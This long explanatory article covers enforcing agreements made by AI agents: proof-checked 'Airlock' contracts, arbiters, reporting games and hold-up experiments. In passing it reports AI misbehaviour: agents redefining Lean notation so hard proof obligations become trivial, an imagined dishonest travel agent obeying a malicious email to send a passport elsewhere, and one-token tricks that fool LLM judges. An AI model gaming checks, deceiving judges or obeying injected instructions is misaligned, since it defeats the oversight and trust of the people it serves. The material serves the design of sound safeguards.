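The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. This statement is called the obligation, and it depends on the contract, on what the agent can currently see, and on a model of the booking tool that lists everything a call might do. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the records in state *s* satisfy all three clauses. Let *D*(*s*, *s′*) mean that, according to the model, the call could take the records from *s* to *s′* at some moment while it runs. For every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that

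- *D*(*s*, *s′*) holds for at least one *s′*, and
- *C*(*s′*) holds for every *s′* for which *D*(*s*, *s′*) holds.

The second condition rules out any call that might break a clause, even temporarily. The first ensures that the model covers the call. Without it, a call the model did not describe would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check.

For the Aurora, the model allows the committed total to stay at zero or rise to €900. Both are below €2,000, the rating of 8 is high enough, and the call doesn't touch the passport, so the proof is short. A small program checks it, and the Airlock then makes the booking and returns the result to the agent. If the agent next asked for a room at up to €1,200, the total could reach €2,100. The obligation would be false, so no valid proof could exist and the Airlock would not make the call.

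The Airlock has to write the obligation itself because an agent that wrote its own could choose something easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues, who use the Lean language, note that agents have already exploited this kind of weakness in a system that accepts Lean proofs. An agent can change the notation so that a statement that looks difficult means something trivial.

Proofs take time to write, and prices or bookings may change in the meantime. Between calls, the Airlock therefore runs a control routine that reads the current records and either waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. A request states how many runs of this routine may pass before the call starts, and the proof must cover every change that could occur in that time. If the agent misses its own limit, it has to submit a new request.

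The control routine may also need to keep a reserve. In another of the preprint's examples, an agent runs computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the jobs cost up to €10 an hour and take up to half an hour to shut down. With a budget of €100, the routine must start shutting them down before the bill can pass €95, because the shutdown could cost another €5.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the travel contract with an imagined session in which the agent is dishonest. The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating. It requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, the Airlock returns the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and tries to follow them. It also claims the fee while the visa is still pending. The rating requests go through, but the booking, the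 attempt to send the passport and the early claim all fail because the agent cannot prove the obligation for any of them, so the Airlock does not have to detect a bribe or recognise a malicious email.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove a commitment guarantee. Once a contract has started, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, including while a call is running, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The guarantee does not depend on the agent's honesty or competence.

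The completion guarantee concerns how a contract ends. A contract of the standard type can end in at most one of three ways:

- It never starts, because a condition such as the deposit is missing.
- It settles, which can happen only if the agent has proved that the goal holds.
- It terminates after the control routine finds an agreed reason, such as a refused visa or an approaching deadline.

If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins either settlement or termination by then. The escrow protects both sides, as it did in the flour deal, because the family cannot withhold the €300 once the agent has proved that the trip is ready, and the agency cannot collect it before then.

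Neither result guarantees the family a holiday. An honest agent may fail to find a room or a proof, in which case the family gets its €300 back but no trip. The Airlock can order a payment, but the bank may fail to complete it.

### What the parties still have to trust

The guarantees require a sound proof checker, an Airlock that runs as designed, and a control routine that itself follows the clauses. Ciliberto and colleagues add three assumptions that connect the formal contract to the world.

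The first is isolation, which means the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. If it also had the password to the family's bank account, it could spend €3,000 without submitting a proof. If the designers added such payments to the tool models, the model of every call would include a possible overspend, so no call would pass and the agent could do nothing useful. Isolation also does not cover the agency's staff, who could phone the hotel and cancel the room.

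The tool models and the records must also stay accurate. If the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the agent could authorise €1,500, then another €1,500 before the first receipt, and each request would seem to fit the budget. The Airlock therefore records the maximum charge before it sends the payment instruction. This works only if the payment provider never charges more than that maximum. Similarly, a genuine confirmation from a hotel does not prove that the hotel will hold the room. If the contract counts a confirmation as a secured room, somebody has to vouch that the hotel will honour it.

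Finally, the terms must describe what the parties want. A contract could require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. The agent could then satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before the parties sign, other AI agents could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for oversights like this one. They have not tested how well this would work.

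The parties may appoint a person or a particular AI model with a fixed prompt as the expert on questions of judgement. In the travel contract, a model rates each hotel from photographs and reviews, and its recorded rating counts as the truth. The proof for the Aurora therefore shows only that the model gave it an 8, and the family could still dislike the hotel. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model.

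The preprint is a first version and covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources or hire subcontractors to a second paper. A computer has checked their proofs in Lean, which makes a mathematical error less likely but doesn't show whether the assumptions hold. They report no practical evaluation, so nobody yet knows how often agents could find proofs in time, what the system would cost, or how often its contracts would match what people meant.

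### Where the competence sits

In this system, the agent that wants to act has to find the proof, which may require long searches and new ideas. The enforcer only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The agent can get help from a separate program that specialises in proofs, since the Airlock's check does not depend on who produced the proof.

A more capable agent can therefore do more under the same contract without needing a more capable enforcer. If it finds a cleverer proof, it can take an action that a weaker agent could not justify, but it still cannot prove a false obligation. The enforcer refuses more of a less capable agent's calls. The agency then risks losing its fee and the family may have to find another agency, but neither the budget nor the passport is in danger.

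This division of work also lets the contract be less restrictive than a fixed set of rules. To keep a three-night trip below €2,000, a cautious rule might allow at most €600 a night. That rule is easy to enforce, but it would reject one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which total €1,900. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent can choose this plan and prove, one booking at a time, that it stays within the budget. Some contracts are so general that no program could decide every possible obligation, but the Airlock can still enforce them because it only has to check the proofs it is given.

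Much of the remaining competence is needed to prepare the contract. Someone has to know how payment providers charge, when hotels cancel and what might go wrong during a call, then write models that allow for all of it. This may take broad knowledge of the world, but the work is done before the agent starts, both sides can have it reviewed, and other contracts can reuse it. Ciliberto and colleagues propose ready-made modules for payments, bookings and similar services, each with its own proofs and a list of conditions its provider must meet.

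The enforcer can allow or block an action without a more generally competent agent when the terms are formal and concern money, documents or bookings that pass through the Airlock. Leskelä presumed that enforcement would depend crucially on such an agent. Her presumption is more plausible for the hotel rating, where the contract relies on an expert's judgement, and for the flour itself, which a program can't physically hold.

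## Judging whether an agreement was kept

When a flood delays the flour lorry by two days, the escrow program automatically refunds the bakery because the deadline has passed. But the two firms might have agreed to give the mill two more days if they had thought of floods when they signed. Their agreement is an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not specify what should happen in every situation. An arbiter has to decide what such a contract requires in the situations it leaves open.

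### Why contracts have gaps

Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends the seller to have to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas.

Some gaps are oversights, but the parties leave others on purpose. Working out a term for an unlikely event may take more effort than the term is worth. One side may also keep quiet about a risk. A mill that knows its road floods every spring has little reason to propose a flood clause, because the bakery would then ask for a lower price. The parties may also expect an arbiter to know more later than they know now. If they write "within a reasonable time" instead of "by Friday noon", a court can consider events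 that neither could have predicted.

Contracts also leave out terms that depend on facts a court cannot verify, even when both firms know them. If damp wheat spoils a batch, the mill can still blame the bakery's ovens, and a court may have no way to tell which account is true.

Adding a verifiable term based on a measurable substitute, such as protein content, can make a contract worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents who have several tasks, only some of them measurable. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a mill that earns a bonus for protein may take less care to keep its flour dry.

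### Filling the gaps from outside the contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how people manage with incomplete contracts by comparing a robot with a human worker. The robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker paid per box will walk around the vase, even though her contract does not mention vases.

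She does so because law and custom add implied terms to her written contract, and she expects to suffer if she ignores them. Her employer may charge her for the vase or dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. The same norms protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job after the employer has locked her out. Both sides are willing to sign an incomplete contract because they expect a neutral process to fill its gaps and can roughly predict how.

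No short list of rules could replace this process. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should probably break the vase. But if the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it would hinder their recovery, perhaps she should not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conclude that AI systems will need to be able to read a community's norms and predict which actions it would punish, as humans can.

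The argument is about how developers specify an AI agent's goals, but it applies equally to an arbiter, and it is the best case for Leskelä's presumption that enforcement needs a generally competent agent. Deciding about the flood takes knowledge of roads and trade customs. The next dispute may depend on entirely different facts, and a program built for one fixed task cannot handle that variety.

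The knowledge needed to judge whether an agreement was kept can be limited to one trade. A retired miller could judge a dispute over a late lorry without being able to judge whether a hotel suits a family. Diamond dealers have long taken disputes to arbitrators from their own industry instead of to the courts. Such an arbiter must handle unforeseen situations, but only those that arise in its trade.

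The argument also assumes that the parties belong to a community with shared norms. Leskelä's powerful AI systems might have no common customs and no history of decided cases. Even a very capable arbiter would then have little to consult about who should bear the cost of a flood, and the parties would find its ruling harder to predict.

### A contract read by a judge model

CT-Bench, the test suite in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, lets a language model act as arbiter in a simple game. Two players start in one corner of a board of 16 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. Most squares are red or blue, and players must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also gets two green chips for the green corners. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and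 a player who doesn't gets nothing.

The players can promise to pay for each other's moves. For instance, the red player may agree to pay for two red squares if the blue player pays for two blue ones. When a payment is due, the player who promised it decides whether to make it.

Six language models from 2025, instructed to be selfish, each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On average, the players failed to make 32% of the promised transfers, either because they refused or because they had run out of the right chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

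In other versions of the game, the players could first negotiate a contract about particular squares. Under a coded contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a short list of squares, colours and payers, which both players had to approve. The game then moved the chips automatically, and a player who could not pay what it owed scored zero. Under a natural-language contract, the judge, Qwen-3-235B, read the whole negotiation each time a player wanted to move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the game moved the chip.

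On the 20 boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. They therefore reached it less often when a model interpreted the agreement than when they had no contract.

The judge does not seem to have caused this. It approved 1,155 moves under natural-language contracts and was wrong on only three, each time mistaking a square for a nearby one that the contract did cover. The researchers attribute the problem to the players instead. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two, so they still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language ones. When players declined to trade,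 they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was in natural language and 74% of the time if it was coded. They apparently relied too heavily on an agreement that was not enough to get them to the goal.

The results therefore show neither that interpretation fails nor that a model can handle hard disputes. The count of three errors covers only the moves the judge approved, so it omits any moves the judge wrongly refused, which could also have kept a player from the goal. The judge's task was also easy, because the board was fully visible, nothing unforeseen could happen, and neither player argued its case. The judge had to find a square mentioned in a conversation, which is simpler than deciding whether a flood excuses a delay.

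The figures are also somewhat noisy. Five of the models played each board only once under each arrangement. GPT-4.1 played each board five times. Using all five games instead of one made a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of natural-language games in which both players finished, but it didn't change the ranking of the contracts.

Coded contracts were particularly useful to players with unreliable partners. In a separate set of games without contracts, Qwen-3-30B moved first and kept only 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, which scored about 3 points on average. With a coded contract, GPT-4.1 scored about 49. The enforcer needed no judgement because the players had settled every relevant question beforehand. The researchers expect coded contracts to do less well in changeable environments, where players cannot foresee every outcome.

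### Getting the parties to tell the court

A court that knows nothing about flour can sometimes get the truth from two firms that do. In 1988, the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo designed games in which it is in each party's interest to report truthfully what both of them know. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through an example by Oliver Hart and Moore that fits the flour trade with a few changes.

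Suppose a batch is worth 14 to the bakery if it is good and 10 if it is poor. Both firms can tell which it is, but the court cannot. They want the bakery to pay what the batch is worth. The contract sets out the following procedure:

1. The bakery declares the flour good or poor. If it says "good", it pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If the bakery says "poor", the mill may accept this or challenge it. If the mill accepts, the bakery pays 10 and the procedure ends.
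3. If the mill challenges, the bakery pays a fine of 9 to a third party. It may then buy the flour for 6.
4. If the bakery buys, the mill receives the 6 and also the fine. If the bakery refuses, the mill pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who gets the flour.

Suppose the flour is good but the bakery says "poor". If the mill challenges, the bakery loses its fine of 9 and then chooses between buying the flour at a price of 6 and the coin toss. Buying gains it 14 − 6 = 8 and the coin toss only 14/2 = 7 on average, so it buys. The mill then gets 9 + 6 = 15, which is more than the 10 it would get by accepting the lie, so it challenges. Lying therefore leaves the bakery with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while telling the truth leaves it with 14 − 14 = 0, so it tells the truth.

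If the flour is poor and the mill challenges the bakery's statement, the bakery gains 10 − 6 = 4 by buying and an average of 5 from the coin toss, so it refuses to buy. The mill then has a 50% chance of getting flour worth 10 and pays a fine of 9, so on average it ends up with 5 − 9 = −4. It does better by accepting the bakery's statement and taking 10.

Only a buyer who received good flour would want to accept the cheap offer, so the buyer's choice shows whether the flour was good. The court never examines the flour, and nobody pays a fine if both sides reason correctly. A simple escrow program could run the procedure, since it only has to record two statements and a choice, move money and toss a coin.

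According to Aghion and colleagues, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole took this idea further in 1999 by showing that a three-stage game whose only equilibrium is truth-telling can overcome the problem of facts that a court cannot verify. Maskin and Tirole also argued that parties need not describe every possible event in advance if they can foresee how the possible outcomes would affect their payoffs. The mill and the bakery could leave floods out of the contract and, if one happened, report what a late delivery was worth. If this worked in practice, a narrow enforcer could handle many incomplete contracts, because the parties would supply the understanding it lacks.

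### How slight doubt undermines the game

These games assume that both sides know the quality of the flour, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues found that even the slightest doubt can make the games fail.

Suppose half of all batches are good, the bakery misjudges one batch in 10,000, and the mill misjudges about one in 100. Suppose also that the bakery always reports honestly. If the mill thinks a batch is good but the bakery reports that it is poor, the mill is more than 99% sure that the flour is poor, because the bakery makes far fewer mistakes. A challenge would earn the mill 15 if the flour were good and cost it 4 if the flour were poor, so it should challenge only if it thinks the chance of good flour is at least about 21%. It puts that chance below 1%, so it accepts the bakery's report.

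The bakery can foresee this, so when the flour is good, it can declare the flour poor and pay 10 for something worth 14. Honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium, because a mill that expected honest reports would also believe a false one. Aghion and colleagues showed that randomising does not fix this. No equilibrium of this game approaches the honest one, even as both firms' error rates shrink towards zero.

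With a different pattern of small errors, they also found an equilibrium in which the bakery always says "poor". The mill never challenges this claim because it expects that, if it did, the bakery would refuse the cheap offer and the mill would be fined.

A cleverer sequence of moves cannot avoid the difficulty altogether either. The general theorem concerns rules that lack a property called Maskin monotonicity. A rule has this property if it keeps choosing the same outcome whenever circumstances change without making any party rank that outcome lower. For example, a rule might set a price of 10 for poor flour. If the flour is good instead, the bakery likes buying at 10 at least as much, and the mill likes selling at 10 just as well. A monotonic rule would therefore keep the price at 10, so any contract that makes the bakery pay more for better flour is not monotonic. The theorem shows that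 for any game with finitely many moves that enforces such a contract when everyone is certain, some arbitrarily small doubt creates an equilibrium with the wrong result.

The theorem shows only that some kinds of doubt are harmful. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) argues that each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and studies only doubts consistent with this. But in the flour example, the original game fails even though the bakery knows better than the mill what the flour is worth to the bakery.

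In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) ran laboratory experiments in which people played a game of Moore and Repullo's type. A substantial number lied even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. Many of the liars doubted that their partners would behave rationally.

Such pessimism can be reasonable, because the fines make some people angry. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines lead people to retaliate against partners who challenge them, even when the challenge is justified. In the flour example, a bakery that has lied about good flour loses only 1 by refusing the cheap offer (it gets 7 instead of 8), but its refusal leaves the mill with −2 instead of 15. If the mill thinks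 there is more than a 29% chance of a refusal, it does better not to challenge, and the lie succeeds.

Later designs work better. Fehr and colleagues took people's desire to reciprocate into account and developed a game with high rates of truth-telling. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed two-stage games in which the parties report at the same time. They proved that these games still work when the parties have small doubts about the facts, and in the laboratory one of the games produced mostly truthful reports with or without such doubts. According to the paper, this game also beat several earlier designs on truth-telling and efficiency, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

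The players in these experiments were people. AI delegates might calculate more reliably and have less desire to punish a fair challenge, but each would also need reason to expect this of the other. Both would have to be able to judge the flour, too. A reporting game lets an enforcer with narrow abilities rely on the parties' competence, so it helps little unless both parties know what happened.

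### How accurate an arbiter has to be

An agreement can work even if its arbiter is sometimes wrong. The acceptable error rates depend on how tempting a breach is and how much an honest party gains from the deal.

Let *s* be what a party gains by dealing honestly, compared with not trading, and let *g* be the additional gain from a breach. Before the deal, the party leaves a deposit *D* with the arbiter, and forfeits it if the arbiter finds a breach. As in the earlier calculation of the mill's penalty, *q* is the share of breaches that the arbiter catches and *f* the share of honest parties that it wrongly condemns. The deposit has to meet two conditions:

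- Honesty must pay at least as well as a breach. This requires (*q* − *f*)*D* ≥ *g*, so the deposit must be at least *g*/(*q* − *f*).
- An honest party must be willing to sign. This requires *s* − *fD* ≥ 0, so the deposit can be at most *s*/*f*.

A deposit that meets both conditions exists only if *g*/(*q* − *f*) is no larger than *s*/*f*, which rearranges to

*q*/*f* ≥ 1 + *g*/*s*.

In the flour deal, a mill that has been paid gains 2 by cheating, and an honest mill gains 2 compared with not trading. The arbiter must therefore be at least twice as likely to condemn a mill that cheated as an honest one. If cheating gains the mill 4 and the gain from honest trade is still 2, the arbiter must be at least three times as likely to do so. The table shows how four arbiters would do in the second case.

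| Breaches caught | Honest parties condemned | Ratio | Smallest deposit that deters breach | Largest deposit an honest party accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 5% | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 4.1 | 200 |

The arbiter that catches 95% of breaches doesn't work here because it rules against so many honest parties that they refuse any deposit large enough to deter cheating. The arbiter that catches only 30% does work, since it seldom rules against honest parties, but it requires a deposit of at least 16, which a small firm may not have.

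An arbiter accurate enough to make a deal credible will still sometimes rule against an honest party. With the smallest sufficient deposit, an honest party loses *g*/(*q*/*f* − 1) on average through these wrong decisions. This loss is 0.8 for both arbiters with a *q*/*f* ratio of 6, and about 0.04 for the most accurate arbiter. Better judgement therefore makes deals more valuable, even when a less accurate arbiter would be enough to make them credible.

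This illustrative calculation assumes that the parties can afford the deposit and care only about average gains, so a possible loss of 20 matters to them only in proportion to its probability. It also assumes that the error rates stay the same whatever the parties do, and that forfeited money does not go to the accuser, who would otherwise have a reason to make false accusations.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If false evidence from accusers led the arbiter that catches 60% of breaches to wrongly condemn 20% of honest parties instead of 10%, only a deposit of exactly 10 would work. If the rate of wrongful condemnation rose above 20%, no deposit would work. A cheat can do similar damage by hiding its breaches so that the arbiter catches a smaller share of them. An arbiter's accuracy on honest evidence is therefore a poor guide to how well it will support commitments between parties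 who can benefit from deceiving it.

### Arbiters already in use

On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so large sums can depend on a disputed decision. For many of its markets, a system called UMA decides whether the event occurred. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set time, it stands. A challenger must also put down a deposit, and an unresolved dispute goes to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token. Because a challenger risks money, like the mill in the reporting game, most answers never need a vote.

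The system rewards people who vote with the majority and penalises the rest, so a voter who cares about these payments will vote for the answer that others are likely to choose. This is usually the true answer, but a voter with a large holding can change what others expect. In March 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not. About $7 million had been traded on the question, and press reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one large holder. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it gave no refunds.

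It can be unclear whether an agreement was kept even when the facts are known. Another Polymarket contract depended on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. The photographs were public, but UMA's voters decided that he had not worn one, after people had traded more than $200 million on the question. Better evidence would not have settled the dispute, because the market's rules did not define "suit".

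A language model can interpret terms more cheaply, and Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint one with a fixed prompt as their expert. Because the model is fixed, both sides can measure its error rates on past cases before they sign, but a dishonest party can also practise on a copy until it finds wording that gets a favourable ruling.

Very little text may be enough to fool an arbiter. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that models checking answers against a reference solution often accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". Training a judge on examples of this trick made it much more resistant, but it may still be vulnerable to new tricks. An arbiter with the same weakness might accept an empty delivery report from the mill.

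A model may also judge honestly but by different standards from human judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the case file made the defendant seem sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o. Sympathy influenced the judges but not the model. Two firms might prefer the model's consistency, but if a flood disrupted their agreement, they should not expect it to rule the way their local court would. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may decide differently.

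The American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for launch in November 2025, initially for construction disputes argued only in writing. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before it becomes binding. Restricting the system to one industry and written evidence narrows its task, and the reviewer can deal with unusual cases. However, the reviewer's agreement with a draft is weak evidence that it is correct, because a person who reads a plausible draft before forming their own view may be inclined to accept it.

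A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of any of these arbiters. If 95 of every 100 parties are honest, a program that acquits everyone is right 95% of the time, but it never catches a breach and so deters nobody. The parties need separate error rates for honest and dishonest cases, measured while people are trying to mislead the arbiter. CT-Bench's count of three wrong approvals gives neither rate.

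### Leskelä's arbitrator

Leskelä's own proposed arbitrator would have a harder task. It would mainly examine the parties before they deal with each other and tell each whether the other's commitment was sincere. It would not have to punish breaches, which might make it more acceptable to AI systems that disagree about what the rules should be.

The arbitrator would need far more computing power than any of the systems it examined, because they could not interpret one another. Several of these systems would build it together, watching each other so that none could secretly bias it. It would probably have no goals beyond arbitration. As the other systems improved, it would have to improve too, using resources from those that expected to benefit.

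Leskelä doubts that an arbitrator could read another system's mind, even if it were far more capable than that system. She points out that no human could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict the animal's next action, let alone what it would want an hour later. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on less direct evidence, such as a system's origins and history or small inconsistencies in its behaviour. Such evidence would expose a system planning to cheat only if the system had left some trace of its plan.

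The main weakness Leskelä identifies is that the arbitrator might use more resources than the additional trade it makes possible is worth. In the flour deal, cooperation raises the two firms' combined gain from 2 to 6. An arbitrator that used resources worth a million units of gain would have to make at least 250,000 such deals possible. If the most valuable agreements came first, the remaining ones might not justify running it. She does not think this would necessarily be a failure, because by then the systems might have settled into reasonably stable cooperation and no longer need the arbitrator.

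Leskelä suggests that human developers could set up a central arbitrator in advance, that AI systems could build one themselves early in their deployment, or that an agent others already trusted could take on the role for its own benefit. She also considers an arrangement without a central arbitrator, which would take fewer resources. If one system trusts a second because they share many components, and the second trusts a third because of their history, the second can vouch for each to the other. In larger networks, systems could trade such assessments as a service. Leskelä thinks this could spread existing trust, but she is unsure that her rough sketch can be turned into a practical system.

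Judging a finished delivery is easier than judging intentions, because the arbiter can look at what the mill did and does not have to predict what it would do in every situation. The arbiter may still need considerable competence if the mill can forge convincing evidence. Confirming that both sides are sincere would not resolve the dispute about the flood, since the mill and the bakery may both have meant to keep their word and still disagree about who should pay for two days without bread.

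## Renegotiation and evasion after signing

Even with an arbiter that never makes a mistake, an agreement can fail when one party asks for new terms and the other would lose too much by refusing. A bakery that has dropped its other flour suppliers may have to pay its mill more than the contract price. The mill has not broken the contract, because both firms have signed a new one.

### The hold-up problem

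Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises when one side spends money on something that is useful only in its dealings with the other, and the other can set or reopen the price afterwards. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied it with AI agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. In one of their scenarios, a vendor can adapt a seawater treatment unit to the fittings in an aquarium's tank walls. Adapting the unit costs the vendor $8,000 and raises its value to the aquarium from $10,000 to $22,000. The vendor has no other customer for the unit and no use for it. The aquarium can see whether the vendor has adapted the unit, but no court can verify this, so a contract cannot make the price depend on it.

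Adapting the unit adds 12 in value at a cost of 8, so the two sides together would gain 4. Suppose they have no contract, and the aquarium names a final price after the vendor decides whether to adapt the unit. If the vendor adapts it, the aquarium can offer 1. The vendor loses 7 by accepting and 8 by refusing, so it accepts. The aquarium would also offer 1 for an unadapted unit, and the vendor would gain 1. The vendor can foresee both offers, so it does not adapt the unit.

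An option contract can change the result. It gives the aquarium the right to buy the unit for 15 after seeing it, and rules out a sale on any other terms. The aquarium would gain 22 − 15 = 7 by buying an adapted unit but lose 5 on an unadapted one, so it buys only if the vendor has adapted. The vendor therefore adapts, since it earns 15 − 8 = 7 by doing so and nothing otherwise.

Now suppose the aquarium may decline the option and then offer a price of its own. It would still gain 7 by paying 15 for an adapted unit, but it would gain 21 by declining and offering 1. The vendor would accept, because it has already spent the 8 on adapting. Adapting therefore leaves the vendor with −7 and not adapting leaves it with 1, so it does not adapt, just as if there were no contract.

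The aquarium ends up with 9 instead of 7 by renegotiating, but a binding option at a price of 12 would be better for both sides, giving the aquarium 10 and the vendor 4. The aquarium can get this result only if the vendor believes that the aquarium will not reopen the price.

### What people and AI agents did

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play 1,440 games of this kind. For each combination of five sets of rules and 96 business scenarios, Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol traded with a copy of itself. The prompts gave each agent all the payoffs and an instruction to maximise its principal's profit.

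Four of the five sets of rules came from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. The table compares how often the seller adapted.

| Rules | Human pairs | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No contract; the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The same, with 15 mentioned as a usual price | not tested | 0% |
| Automatic sale at 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
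| Option to buy at 15, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option to buy at 15, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

The AI sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. In the other 288 games, which offered an automatic sale at 15, every buyer refused to sign. A seller with a guaranteed price has no reason to spend 8 on adapting, so the buyer would have paid 15 for a unit worth 10.

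Since no seller adapted under the renegotiable option, these games could not show how a buyer would have treated one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted. None used the renegotiable option, and none offered more than 1 for a unit worth 22, so the sellers had been right not to rely on the buyers' generosity.

People invested more often under the renegotiable option than without a contract, although the buyer could set the price afterwards in both cases. Standard models of concern for the other side's payoff do not explain the difference, because they predict the same investment in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acts as a reference point, a benchmark for what each side feels entitled to. A buyer who signed a contract that mentions 15 may then find it harder to offer 1. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in *How Do Informal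 Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* that this mechanism persists in experiments where people make informal agreements and can revise their terms later. The AI agents showed no sign of this effect.

### What the agents' competence achieved

Confusion did not cause the agents' failure to cooperate. After the games, they correctly answered every question the researchers asked about the rules. When deciding whether to sign, buyers estimated the chance that the seller would adapt at 99% on average under the binding option and at no more than 5% under any of the other rules.

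In a second set of games, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option whether or not the seller adapted, and adapting would only cost the seller money. In one case, the option price was 10 and the unit was worth 14 to the buyer without adaptation and 42 with it. No seller adapted in any of the 48 games of this type, though a seller that adapted whenever the option price covered its cost would have done so. The agents were therefore not simply repeating a textbook answer about options either.

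The result did not depend on the instruction to maximise profit. In another 1,152 games, half of them without that instruction, sellers still always adapted under the binding option and never under the renegotiable one. In ContractSim, telling models to keep their contracts greatly reduced breaches. The same advice might have less effect in the option games, because a buyer that declines an option and offers a lower price breaks no term.

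In a separate test, greater competence helped an agent use the power to set a price, but it did not protect an agent that lacked this power. The agent was a buyer that had to decide how much to invest before trading with an automated pricing program. When the program set the price, Opus and Sol invested nothing, and two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, almost never invested either. When the agent set the price, Opus and Sol always made the most profitable choice. The smaller models, when given only the basic rules, missed the highest possible profit, which averaged 137, by about 32 for Haiku and 89 for Luna, largely because they offered much more than the lowest price the program would have accepted.

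The contract games tested one-off deals with a few possible moves, and both sides knew the payoffs exactly. A buyer that wanted the seller's cooperation next year would have a reason to pay more than 1. All the evidence from these games comes from two models, and Opus never played against itself. The human participants also played under different conditions, so the gap between 67.2% and zero may partly reflect the set-up. Still, the results are strong evidence that two capable agents can understand a mutually profitable deal and fail to make it because it lacks a binding term.

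### Making a ban on renegotiation binding

Yao and colleagues recommend an option that excludes renegotiation, provided the parties can commit to excluding it. This is difficult because once the aquarium has declined the option, the vendor is left with a unit that is useless to the vendor but worth 22 to the aquarium, so both would gain from a new deal. Courts generally let parties change their contract if both agree. The parties could promise to pay a third party a penalty if they renegotiate, but they could then pay the third party to release them, as the seller could in Schelling's house example.

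A simple program may be a better enforcer than a court here. Suppose the treatment unit needs a digital key to run, and the vendor deposits the only copy with a program that releases it for 15 and deletes it after Friday. The aquarium then gains nothing by declining the option and offering 1 the following week. A generally competent enforcer would see that releasing the key at the lower price helps both remaining parties, and might be persuaded to do so. The program offers more protection because no argument can change the terms on which it releases the key.

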